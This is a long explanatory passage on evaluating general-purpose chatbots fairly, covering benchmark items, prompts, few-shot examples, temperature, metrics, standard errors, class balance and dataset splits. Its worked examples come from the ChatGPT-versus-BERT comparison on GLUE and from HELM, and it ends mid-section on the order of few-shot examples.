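# Comparing general-purpose chatbots fairly across several language tasks

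## What has to be the same when chatbots are compared

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a program that answers written requests of almost any kind. The same chatbot can judge whether a film review is favourable and answer an exam question in chemistry. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To compare chatbots, evaluators mostly use benchmarks, which are collections of questions with known answers. They ask each model the questions, mark the replies and compare the percentages of correct answers.

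If one model scores 84% on a task and another scores 81%, we can conclude that the first is better at the task only if nothing but the model differed between the two runs. This is hard to arrange because the score also depends on half a dozen choices unrelated to the model, and the evaluator does not control all of them.

Such comparisons often use three benchmarks. GLUE, by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), combines nine English tasks on single sentences and sentence pairs. MMLU, the test from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects. GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Guessing on these yields 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes. Even GPQA-Diamond no longer separates the best models. The top score in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), by the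 benchmarking company Vals AI, is 95.45%, and the company has stopped testing new releases on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls benchmarks made of short, text-only, easily graded questions obsolete. But the old tests are still very useful for studying how comparisons go wrong, because so many people have run them in so many different ways.

### One film review, from dataset to score

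The sentence "it 's a charming and often affecting journey ." (spacing as in the original) is from SST-2, the sentiment task in GLUE. Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models, lists it with the label "positive". The sentence and its label together make one item, which is a test question with its reference answer.

SST-2 is divided into three fixed parts, called splits. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 items for training, 872 for validation (also called development) and 1,821 for testing. The test labels are not public, so an evaluator who wants a score on the test split has to upload the model's answers to the GLUE website. The validation split is easier to use because anyone can download its sentences with their labels. *Is ChatGPT a Good Sentiment Analyzer?* (2023) reports ChatGPT's accuracy on all 872 validation items, while *Can ChatGPT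 Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses 25 positive and 25 negative ones drawn at random. An evaluator can give every model the same items but cannot make sure that no model was trained on them, since a company that trains a chatbot on text from the web may have included them. The presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data is called contamination, and it is very hard for anyone outside the company to rule out.

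Next, the sentence goes into a prompt template, the fixed wording and layout that surround each item. Zhong and colleagues used "For the sentence: '[text]', is the sentiment in this sentence positive or negative?" They had asked ChatGPT to propose templates, tried five on the sentiment task, saw only slight differences and kept one. This did no harm because their other models were older classifiers that need no prompt, but it could have been unfair to a second chatbot, which would have been tested with a question worded by ChatGPT.

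The evaluator may also put a few solved examples, called few-shot examples, before the item. A test with none is zero-shot, and a test with five is 5-shot. The examples should come from the training split, so that no test item gives away its own answer. On the 50 SST-2 items, ChatGPT scored 92% zero-shot, 96% with one example and 98% with five. These scores correspond to 46, 48 and 49 correct sentences, so the whole gain is three sentences. Zhong and colleagues also found that results depended on which examples they showed, most of all when they showed only one. The evaluator can fix the number, text and order of the examples. MMLU settles part of this choice by setting aside five development questions per subject for use as examples.

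Software called evaluation code, or a harness, builds the prompts, usually sends them to the model, and scores the answers. One widely used free harness, lm-evaluation-harness, has a settings file for each task. Its *Task Configuration Reference* lists fields for the maximum length of the reply, the text at which the model must stop, and the number of times to repeat each item (once by default).

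Chatbots also have to be compared at the same temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model is choosing between "positive" and "negative", and "positive" is correct. If it gives "positive" a probability of 70%, it will be right seven times in ten at temperature one and always at zero. If it gives "positive" only 30%, it will be right three times in ten at temperature one and never at zero. A lower temperature therefore reduces noise but can also change the expected score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from one third to one. The same model's expected score is 67% at temperature one and 75% at zero.

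Even with identical settings, results can depend on the provider, the company or server that runs the model and answers the evaluator's requests. Nine countries and the European Union jointly publish testing guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different providers, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Replies also vary at temperature zero, partly because servers process requests in batches. With a commercial chatbot, an evaluator can often do little more than record which provider answered and on what date.

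Answer extraction is the rule that turns a model's reply, which may be one word or a whole paragraph, into an answer that can be marked. For film reviews, a simple rule would take whichever of the words "positive" and "negative" appears first, but it would wrongly record "Not a negative word in it, so positive" as negative. For GPQA-Diamond, Vals AI asks models to finish with "The correct answer is (insert answer here)" and then searches the reply for a few set phrases followed by a letter in parentheses. Read literally, the search pattern gives no credit to a model that concludes "the correct answer is C", without the parentheses, even if C is right. The evaluator controls the rule completely and should apply the same one to every model. The rule may still lower one model's score more than another's, because models differ in how closely they follow a requested format.

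Probability scoring avoids the need to extract an answer from the model's text. The evaluation code compares the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as continuations of the prompt, and counts the more probable one as the answer. This suits models that answer immediately, but not those that reason in writing first. It also requires access to the probabilities, which many providers do not release, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. For most commercial chatbots, the evaluator therefore still has to extract the answer from the text.

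### From right and wrong to a percentage

The model scores one on the "charming journey" example if it answers "positive" and zero if it does not. Accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly. It is easy to understand, but also easy to misread when one label is much more common than the other.

GLUE has a good example. In MRPC, its task of deciding whether two news sentences mean the same, 68% of the pairs do. A program that ignores the sentences and always answers "same" has an accuracy of 68%. Balanced accuracy exposes it: one computes the accuracy separately for each correct label and takes the plain average, here 100% on the "same" pairs and 0% on the others, so 50%. F1 works differently. One picks a label of interest, say "same". Precision P is the share of the model's "same" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true "same" pairs that the model found.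 Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

When "same" is the label of interest, the program that always answers "same" has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 81%. F1 therefore overstates the program's ability even more than its accuracy of 68% does. When "different" is the label of interest, the program's F1 is zero by the usual convention, because it never gives that answer. An F1 score therefore means little unless the evaluator names the label. On Zhong and colleagues' 50 sentiment items, accuracy and balanced accuracy are always equal because each label has 25 items.

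Scores also have to be averaged the same way for every model, and because the evaluator fully controls this step, there is no excuse for doing otherwise. The overall GLUE score gives every task equal weight, although one has 146 test items and another has 391,000. Two more right answers in the small task therefore raise the total about as much as five thousand more in the large one. The standard procedure for MMLU is to average over all questions instead of over the 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues report that this choice moves results by several percentage points.

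Chance is another matter. The items in a benchmark are a sample of the questions somebody could have asked, and another sample would have given another score. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. A single mark of zero or one has variance p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, and averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. Taking the square root gives

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

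The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is the usual 95% interval. For a model that gets 80% right:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 14,000 | 0.3 points | 79.3% to 80.7% |

Zhong and colleagues' sentiment sample has 50 film reviews, GPQA-Diamond has roughly 200 items, and MMLU has roughly 14,000. A three-point lead is meaningful evidence of a real difference on MMLU but almost none on 50 reviews. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 200 items and both models near 80%, it is 4 points, so a lead has to reach about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A paired comparison, which compares the two models' results item by item, can often detect a smaller difference.

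The formula assumes that the items are independent, but often they are not. Reading tests tend to have several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, one such test, Miller got a standard error of 1.34 points after adjusting for this grouping, compared with 0.44 without the adjustment.

Part of the chance error comes from the model's own randomness. According to *evalci* (2026), the scores from two runs of one model at a temperature above zero can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Repeating each item helps up to a point. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

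### Two meanings of "fair"

Adding more test questions does not average out the effect of prompt wording, because every question uses the same wording. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on school science questions from the ARC benchmark, using two common formats. In the "cloze" format, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the evaluation code checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 50.1% with cloze and 72.4% with letters. Falcon-7B, a model of the same size and year, scored 40.2% with cloze and 25.9% with letters, which is about what guessing would yield.

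A same-input comparison gives every model identical prompts and settings, while a best-effort comparison adapts them to each model so that it performs as well as it can. An evaluator using the first method, with lettered options for both models, will report that Mistral leads by 46 points. The lead falls to 32 points under the second method, when each model gets the format that suits it. Evaluators can call either procedure fair, and the difference in results doesn't mean that one of them made a mistake.

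Part of the case for identical inputs is practical, since they take little work, outsiders can check them, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of having worked harder on a favourite. The objection is that Falcon's 25.9% mostly reflects its trouble with lettered options, not its knowledge of science. Best effort avoids this problem, but then somebody has to decide when the effort was good enough. In the university textbook *Natural Language Processing*, Arabov (2026) asks for the same test material and the same budget in any fair comparison, which at least makes the effort countable. The evaluator also needs separate items for trying out prompts, or the final score will partly reward lucky guesses about the test. The International Network would keep the scoring identical in every case and fix the prompts more or less strictly depending on the purpose of the test.

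The choice of prompt can change which model scores higher. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with five ways of prompting. On 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 84.0% and GPT-4o 81.1% with a public leaderboard's standard prompt. With each model's best prompt, GPT-4o scored 90.7% and Gemini 84.2%. By the formula above, Gemini's lead was within the range of chance, and GPT-4o's was well outside it. Choosing each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions themselves inflates both results slightly, but hardly by six points.

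But GPT-4o scored 90.7% with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, and when Aali and colleagues gave Gemini the same prompt, it scored 83.1%. So two comparisons, each using identical prompts for both models, rank the models differently on these problems.

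## Class balance and dataset splits in the 2023 test of ChatGPT against BERT

Zhong and colleagues tested ChatGPT in February 2023, less than three months after its release. Models of its kind had a reputation for writing well but classifying badly, and they wanted to find out whether ChatGPT could perform as well as models made for classification. The models are now outdated, but the paper gives enough detail to work out how much of the result came from the chatbot and how much from the choice of items.

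The test covered eight of the nine GLUE tasks. For seven of them, the sample had 25 validation items per label, or 50 items for a task with two labels and 75 for a task with three. The eighth, STS-B, has no labels to balance because the model rates the similarity of two sentences on a scale, so its sample was 50 items spread over the scale. Each task had one prompt template. The template for MRPC, the task about pairs of news sentences, used the question "do these two sentences have the same semantics?"

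The test compared ChatGPT with base and large versions of BERT, which Google released in 2018, and of RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of BERT. These models are not chatbots, and to classify text with one, a developer has to fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of the task. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on the full training split of every task, so "BERT-base" in their results refers to a separate fine-tuned model for each task, while ChatGPT is the same model throughout.

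### How much help the chatbot gets

The averages below follow GLUE's rule of averaging the two metrics first for any task that has two. A "worked" example is a few-shot example that includes the reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Preparation for each task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | fine-tuned | 87.8 |
| ChatGPT | five worked examples | 86.2 |
| BERT-large | fine-tuned | 85.4 |
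| RoBERTa-base | fine-tuned | 84.7 |
| ChatGPT | one worked example | 84.3 |
| ChatGPT | five plain examples | 83.8 |
| ChatGPT | no examples, told to go step by step | 83.7 |
| BERT-base | fine-tuned | 79.2 |
| ChatGPT | none | 78.7 |
| ChatGPT | one plain example | 78.5 |

ChatGPT ranks last of the five models without help and second with five worked examples. Which ranking matters depends on whether labelled data is available. Somebody with thousands of labelled sentence pairs can fine-tune BERT, and will want to know whether a chatbot comes close enough to BERT's performance to make fine-tuning unnecessary. The BERT scores are mostly irrelevant to somebody with no labelled data, who can't fine-tune any model.

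MRPC shows why a few examples can help ChatGPT so much. In some of the pairs it got wrong, both sentences report a rise or fall in the same quantity but give different figures. ChatGPT called these sentences the same in meaning, but the dataset's labellers had called them different. Either answer is defensible given the wording of the prompt. BERT could learn the labellers' standard from 3,668 training pairs, whereas ChatGPT was initially given no examples. Five plain examples raised its accuracy on the task from 66% to 76%, and five worked examples raised it to 82%.

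Zhong and colleagues had ChatGPT draft the reasoning steps for the worked examples and then corrected them by hand, an effort they describe as nontrivial. ChatGPT's 86.2 is a best-effort score that partly reflects this manual work.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) made a similar comparison in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, testing a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base against eight large language models that were given no examples. On RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, all eight beat RoBERTa's 70.8%, scoring between 80.1% and 91.3%. On MNLI, a similar task with three labels, only three beat RoBERTa's 87.8%, the best by 1.5 points. RTE has 2,500 training items and MNLI has 393,000. Two tasks don't prove much, but fine-tuning an older model is plausibly worthwhile mainly when there is a lot of training data.

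### The same answers at another class balance

On MRPC, ChatGPT recognised 22 of the 25 paraphrases (88%) and 11 of the 25 pairs that differ in meaning (44%). BERT-base managed 22 and 23 (88% and 92%). Let π be the share of paraphrases in a test, a the accuracy on paraphrases and b the accuracy on the other pairs. Then

accuracy = πa + (1 − π)b.

With 25 pairs of each kind, π is one half, and ChatGPT's accuracy is 66%. The pairs came from an unbalanced validation split. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), 68.4% of its 408 pairs are paraphrases, which makes 279 paraphrases and 129 non-paraphrases. If ChatGPT had answered all 408 pairs and kept the same accuracy on each kind as in the sample, it would have got about 302 right, or 74%.

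ChatGPT's F1 also changes, rising from 72% to 82% when "same" is the label of interest. Its recall stays at 88%, but its precision rises from 61% to 77% because the test now contains fewer pairs that it could wrongly call the same.

The next table shows the results of this calculation for three mixes and includes the program that always answers "same". Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, in percent.

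| Share of paraphrases | ChatGPT | BERT-base | Always "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the sample) | 66.0 / 72.1 | 90.0 / 89.8 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| 68.4% (the validation split) | 74.1 / 82.3 | 89.3 / 91.8 | 68.4 / 81.2 |
| 1% (a search for rare duplicates) | 44.4 / 3.1 | 92.0 / 18.0 | 1.0 / 2.0 |

BERT-base's accuracy is 24 points higher than ChatGPT's in the first row, 15 points higher in the second and almost 48 points higher in the third, although the models are the same in every row. Both recognise 88% of paraphrases, so the whole gap comes from the other pairs and widens as their share increases.

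The change in class balance raises ChatGPT's score by 8 points, from 66% to 74%, but raises the score of the program that ignores the sentences by 18 points, so the higher score is not a better result for ChatGPT. Measured by F1 on the validation split's own class balance, ChatGPT is barely a point ahead of that program.

The choice of class mix also changes the overall ranking. If only MRPC is reweighted, out of the eight tasks, ChatGPT's zero-shot average becomes 79.8 and BERT-base's becomes 79.3, which puts ChatGPT ahead instead of BERT-base. For QQP, the equivalent task with pairs of questions from Quora, the results per label can be calculated from the published accuracy and F1. If QQP is reweighted too, ChatGPT still leads, 79.3 to 78.9.

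All of this assumes that matching and non-matching pairs are each as hard in the new mix as in the old one. That is reasonable for the second row, because the sample came from that split, but doubtful for the third. In a real search for duplicates, most non-matching pairs would be unrelated, and both models would reject them more easily than they reject MRPC's near misses.

### Which mix to use

A balanced sample is useful for testing whether a model can tell two kinds of text apart, because both kinds count equally, blind guessing gets 50%, and the rarer label has enough items to measure. A sample at natural frequencies is better for estimating how often the model will be wrong in use, but only if its frequencies match those the model will meet there. The 68% in MRPC reflects how its makers collected candidate pairs, and there is no particular reason to expect the same share in a newspaper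 archive or at a help desk.

True matches are very rare in many applications, and *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) deals with such cases. Suppose a forum compares 10,000 pairs of posts, of which 100 are real duplicates. At the rates above, both models would find 88 of the duplicates, but BERT-base would also wrongly flag 792 other pairs, and ChatGPT would wrongly flag 5,544. A moderator could perhaps cope with 792 false alarms, but 5,544 would make the system hardly worth using.

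Class balance can also decide which model scores higher. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, compared ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on the 277 validation items of RTE. ChatGPT was right on 92.5% of the entailment pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first, and on 78.6% of the rest. GPT-3.5 was right on 70.6% and 90.8%. The split is close to balanced, and ChatGPT leads on it by 85.9% to 80.1%. At these rates, GPT-3.5 would lead if fewer than about 36% of the pairs were entailment pairs. If 20% were, it would lead by 86.8% to 81.4%.

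These calculations require only each model's accuracy on each label, which means two numbers per model for a task with two labels, so the models don't need to be run again. If evaluators publish those numbers, readers can work out the results for any mix of labels. Evaluators who publish a single number should at least say which metric it is. On the QQP test split, BERT-base has an accuracy of 89.2% and an F1 of 71.2%. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) compared rival models on this task but left out the results from two earlier papers, one of which appeared to have reported only F1 and the other only accuracy.

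### What fifty items can show

Drawing a set number of items from each label is a form of stratified sampling. It takes some chance out of the result, because luck no longer affects how many paraphrases end up in the sample. With 25 items per label and both labels counting equally, the standard error is

√( ¼ × [a(1 − a)/25 + b(1 − b)/25] ).

Using the formula for stratified samples, ChatGPT's 66% accuracy on MRPC has a standard error of 5.9 points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 12 points either way, or 54% to 78%. The simpler formula for unstratified samples would give a margin of 13 points. ChatGPT's 44% accuracy on pairs that differ in meaning is based on only 25 items, so its margin is wider, at 19 points.

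ChatGPT's gap to BERT-base on this task is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT got 17 pairs wrong and BERT-base got 5 wrong. The case least favourable to BERT-base is that the two never failed on the same pair, which leaves 17 pairs that only BERT-base got right and 5 that only ChatGPT got right. Even then, McNemar's test shows that if the models were equally good, BERT-base would be right on 17 or more of these 22 pairs less than 1% of the time.

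Pooling the chance errors of the eight tasks gives a standard error of roughly 2 points for ChatGPT's overall average. Its half-point deficit against BERT-base is therefore too small to show which model is better, as is the small lead it gets from reweighting. The 1.6-point gap between RoBERTa-large and ChatGPT with five worked examples could also be due to chance.

Zhong and colleagues anticipated the objection that their results might be due to chance, so they repeated the RTE test on all 277 validation items. Most of the pattern held, and worked examples helped on the full set as well. On the sample of 50, a single plain example had cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 88% to 80%, but on the full set accuracy only fell from 83.8% to 83.4%. They had attributed the drop on the sample, and similar drops, to a poor match between the random example and the test items. They do show that the choice of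 example affects the result on CoLA, a grammar task, but on the full RTE set there was hardly a drop to explain.

Scores also differ between studies that test every item. On the full RTE validation set, Zhong and colleagues report 83.8% accuracy for ChatGPT, and Qin and colleagues report 85.9%. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, report a macro F1 of 88.1%. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, and it is close to accuracy when the labels are nearly balanced. All three groups tested in early 2023 and none sampled items, so sampling cannot explain the differences. They used different prompts, and probably different versions of ChatGPT.

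### Why the items came from the validation split

GLUE's test labels are hidden, so evaluators can upload answers to get a total score but can't draw a balanced sample of 25 items from each class. They also can't reweight the results, because the test split's class mix is unknown. That mix can differ from the training split's, as Wang and colleagues note for QQP.

Researchers use the validation split in different ways. *EmbBERT* (2025) uses all of it as the test set. *Improving Prompt Tuning with Learned Prompting Layers* (2023) splits MRPC's 408 validation pairs in half, using one half to choose settings and the other to compute the final score. Results with the same "MRPC" label may therefore be based on 50, 204, or 408 pairs, or on the 1,725 pairs of the official test split.

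Halving the split makes sense because a developer who tries several training settings and keeps the one with the best validation score will get a slightly inflated score on those same items. Zhong and colleagues took their settings for the BERT models from their own earlier work. If that work chose the settings by validation score, the BERT models had a small advantage.

Zhong and colleagues took their few-shot examples from the training split, which also lets every evaluator score the same items. If the examples came from the validation split, evaluators would have to remove them from the test, and two evaluators who used different examples would score different items.

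Separate splits can still overlap in content. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* describes a split of QQP in which no question appears in both training and test, and calls it more challenging than GLUE's split, where questions recur. A BERT model fine-tuned on GLUE's training split may therefore be evaluated on validation questions it has already seen. A chatbot prompted without examples doesn't have this advantage unless its developer trained it on the same data.

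Nobody can draw the same sample again from a description such as "25 random items per class". To make that possible, the evaluator has to publish the dataset version, split and row number of every item used, including the few-shot examples. Publishing the seed, the starting number of a random-number generator, also helps, but it isn't enough on its own because the same seed can pick different rows after a software update or a change in the order of the file. It is also better to publish the model's answer to each item than just the total, because a paired comparison needs the individual answers. Kocoń and colleagues put their numbered cases in a public spreadsheet.

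An evaluation should also record details of the models, as *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) does well. For each of ten models, it lists the company, the exact model identifier, the date of the queries, the limit on reply length and any change to the reasoning setting. One set of runs used temperature zero and seed 42. This seed applies to the model's choice of tokens and doesn't affect which items the evaluator drew, so a paper that mentions "seed 42" should make clear which kind of seed it means.

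### Standard splits against random ones

A standard split is a fixed division of a dataset that everybody uses, like GLUE's. It makes results comparable across papers, but it also means that a whole field competes on the same items for years. Researchers have argued over whether this distorts rankings of part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, a verb and so on.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, collected nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported as the best of its time on the same sections of the *Wall Street Journal*. Six of them still ran. When they retrained and tested these six on the standard split, the taggers ranked in the same order as in the published results, and every difference was significant by McNemar's test. Gorman and Bedrick then divided the sentences again at random, with 80% for training,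 10% for development and 10% for testing, and retrained and retested every tagger. They did this twenty times, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests.

Four of the five improvements from one tagger to the next best held up in at least 19 of the 20 random splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. The Stanford tagger scored 97.35% to LAPOS's 97.22% on the standard split, but it was significantly better in only one random split and worse in two. On a second version of the data, with the labels checked and redone, the Stanford tagger was never significantly better and was worse in 14 of 20 splits. LAPOS significantly beat the tagger below it in only 7 of 20.

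The test sets had around 100,000 words or more, so the standard error was tiny and would not have revealed the problem. Gorman and Bedrick suspect that developers unconsciously fit their systems to the quirks of the familiar test set, and that papers without a new record seldom get published. They recommend adding random splits to the comparison. Most of the published ranking was reproduced, and the difference that was not was originally only 0.13 points.

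Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, agree that standard splits overstate how well models perform, but think that random splits do too. Shuffling sentences puts parts of the same article into both the training and test sets. Gorman and Bedrick had noticed this themselves. In the standard split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in one training article and once in the test set. Shuffling tends to even out such imbalances, and scores on the random splits were slightly higher.

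The experiment by Søgaard and colleagues covered seven tasks. For each, they compared scores on random splits with scores on three other kinds of test: one made of the longest sentences, one chosen to differ as much as possible from the training data, and one of new text from a similar source. To compare across tests they used the share of a random guesser's error that the model removes,

r = (p − g) / (1 − g),

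where p is the model's score and g the guesser's. In one task the model has to spot whether two neighbouring words have changed places. It removed 81% of the error on random splits, 80% on the standard split, about 70% on the long sentences and on the deliberately different ones, and 45% on sentences from other books.

Random splits overestimated performance in all seven tasks and could also produce the wrong ranking. Removing one component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on text from another news agency. Søgaard and colleagues would like benchmarks to include several independently collected test sets or, failing that, deliberately biased splits.

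*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) finds no consensus on this question in earlier studies and attributes this to the small range of languages, datasets and models they covered. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A random split tests whether one system would beat another on more text of exactly the same kind, while new text tests whether it would do so in use. The second question is the one that matters to most readers, and Søgaard and colleagues have the better evidence on it.

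Only part of this applies to chatbots, because both experiments retrained the models for every split, and evaluators don't retrain ChatGPT to run a benchmark. Redividing GLUE would change the test items and the examples in the prompt, and the standard error already accounts for chance variation in the items. Redividing would matter more for the fine-tuned BERT models.

New text is useful for testing chatbots too, especially since the old items may be in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new MNLI-type items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Mistral Large 3, one of the eight models they tested, scored 98.2% on the items written in MNLI's style, against 80.7% on MNLI. This new sample was easier, probably because they kept only items that volunteers had independently given the intended label. New items can therefore be used to compare models with each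 other, but scores on them can't be compared with scores on the old ones.

### Larger samples, then and now

In early 2023 ChatGPT had no official programming interface, which largely explains samples of 50. Kocoń and colleagues instead used unofficial software and up to 20 accounts to send ChatGPT more than 38,000 prompts from 25 tasks. When a dataset was too large, they took a random sample, often of 1,000 items, without balancing the labels. They used macro F1 where they could, to keep common labels from dominating the scores. In their spam task, 966 of 1,115 text messages are harmless, so a program that never reports spam has an accuracy of 87% but a macro F1 of only 46%.

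Macro F1 can depend heavily on a few items when some labels are very rare. One task is to identify the emotions in Reddit comments using 28 possible labels, the rarest of which applies to 6 of 5,427 test comments. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about one such comment, and the answer to it largely determines one twenty-eighth of the final score. Sampling a minimum number of items per label would have avoided this.

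ChatGPT scored lower than the best specialised model on all 25 tasks, averaging 56.5% against 73.7%. For 14 tasks, Kocoń and colleagues ran the specialised model themselves, often because the original paper had used a different split. For the other 11, they copied the score from a paper, so the two models may have been tested on different items. They also excluded ChatGPT's replies when they couldn't extract a valid label, which slightly favours ChatGPT. The average gap of 17 points is large enough that the general conclusion probably holds. Smaller gaps are less reliable, such as the 4 points on RTE, where the specialised model's score came from a paper.

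Qin and colleagues used the whole test split of each of their 20 datasets, or the whole validation split where test labels were unavailable, and gave ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 the same instructions without examples. This is a cleaner comparison than one between a prompted and a fine-tuned model, but a whole split can still be small. On CB, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, ChatGPT's lead of 89.3% to 83.9% is a difference of three items out of 56.

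A balanced sample can reveal when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models, all given the same prompt, could tell 582 human-written abstracts from 582 machine-written ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B answered "human" almost every time and scored about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78% and DeepSeek-R1 71%. If nine in ten of the abstracts had been human-written, the three models that almost always answered "human" would have scored about 90%.

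The November 2026 paper by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shows how much of this has become routine. They keep GLUE's original splits and score models on the validation items, with one prompt template per task. For the two largest tasks, MNLI and QQP, they give the commercially hosted models a fixed sample of 2,000 items, stratified by label. Their few-shot prompts use five items from the training split, balanced across labels and drawn with a fixed seed. They fine-tune each BERT-type model three times with different seeds and report the average. They still take a shortcut with Grok 4.7, which can't run without reasoning first and answered only the first 400 items of each task. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error is 2 points with 400 items and 0.9 with 2,000, compared with 5.7 for a sample of 50.

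## HELM and the use of the same few-shot examples for every model

In 2022, it was often impossible to compare two language models by their published scores, because nobody had tested both on the same task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), checked which of 30 models already had published results on 16 core tasks, including MMLU, film reviews and news summaries. On average, a model had results on 17.9% of the tasks. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common. Several other models, such as YaLM from the Russian company Yandex, had no public results. Even scores on the same dataset weren't always comparable. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, T5's scores came from fine-tuning,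 while those of OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, came from prompting.

Liang and colleagues then ran all 30 models themselves, which raised the share from 17.9% to 96.0%. The other 4% is missing because five models did not return the probabilities that some tasks need, and faults in AI21 Labs' interface spoiled a few more results. The evaluation took 17.4 million queries. Those to commercial models cost $38,001, and those to open models used about 19,500 hours of processor time.

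### One protocol for thirty models

A HELM prompt usually has a short instruction, then five solved examples from the training split, then the item. Liang and colleagues chose five because GPT-3's developers had done so. They used fewer examples when the texts were long, so that the prompt would fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. Context windows differ in size, so two models did not necessarily get the same number of examples on tasks with long texts.

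HELM chooses the examples by going through the labels from most to least common and drawing one training item at random for each. The prompt has five examples, so in a task with more than five labels, only the five most common appear. In a task with two labels, one label always has at least one more example than the other, because five examples can't be split evenly.

In HELM, Liang and colleagues gave every model the same five examples for every item in the test. GPT-3's developers had drawn new examples for each item, so the effect of any one draw averaged out over a long test. Liang and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because a user who has only five labelled examples has to use the same five every time. Fixing the examples makes the score depend more on which ones are drawn, so they ran everything three times, with a new draw each time.

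Liang and colleagues capped each test at 1,000 items, which gives a standard error of 1.3 points for a model that gets 80% right. They set the temperature to zero for tasks with short correct answers and to 0.3 for news summaries. For most tasks they ended the model's reply at the first line break rather than at a length limit, because models split text into tokens differently and a 20-token limit would let one model write more than another. They also set a length limit, but only to prevent endless replies.

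HELM is almost purely a same-input comparison, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't suit every model. T0++, a model from the BigScience project, is meant to work without examples, and T5 was never meant to learn from examples in a prompt or to follow instructions, yet both got five examples like every other model. Liang and colleagues recommend that developers state how others should test their models, which would bring the comparison somewhat closer to a best-effort one.

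### Three draws, and zero to sixteen examples

To measure how much the choice of examples affected scores, Liang and colleagues took the gap between each model's best and worst score on each task across the three draws. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap across tasks was below 3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of three draws are on average 1.7 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 3 points suggests a standard deviation of a little under 2 points. That is at least as large as the chance error from using 1,000 items, and a longer test would not reduce this variation between draws.

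The gap was much larger on some tasks. In one version of NaturalQuestions, where the model gets a real search query and a passage that contains the answer, the median gap was 17 points. The largest GPT-3 model had an F1 of 0.376 with one set of examples, 0.611 with another and 0.636 with the third. An evaluator who had drawn only the first set would have greatly underestimated this model.

Liang and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to sixteen, leaving out the commercial models to save money. Every model improved clearly when it got one example instead of none, and some started from 0%. The exception was summarizing news, where nearly all models did better without an example, perhaps because the reference summaries in that dataset are poor examples to imitate. Adding more examples after the first did not help consistently across models and tasks. OPT-175B, Meta's largest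 model in the test, was the only one to improve at every step, and only on three tasks.

So most of the improvement came from the first example, and the choice of examples could matter more than the number. Two papers from 2021 explain why.

### Label balance and order

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews from SST-2 and then a new one to classify. Changing only the order of the four examples raised accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

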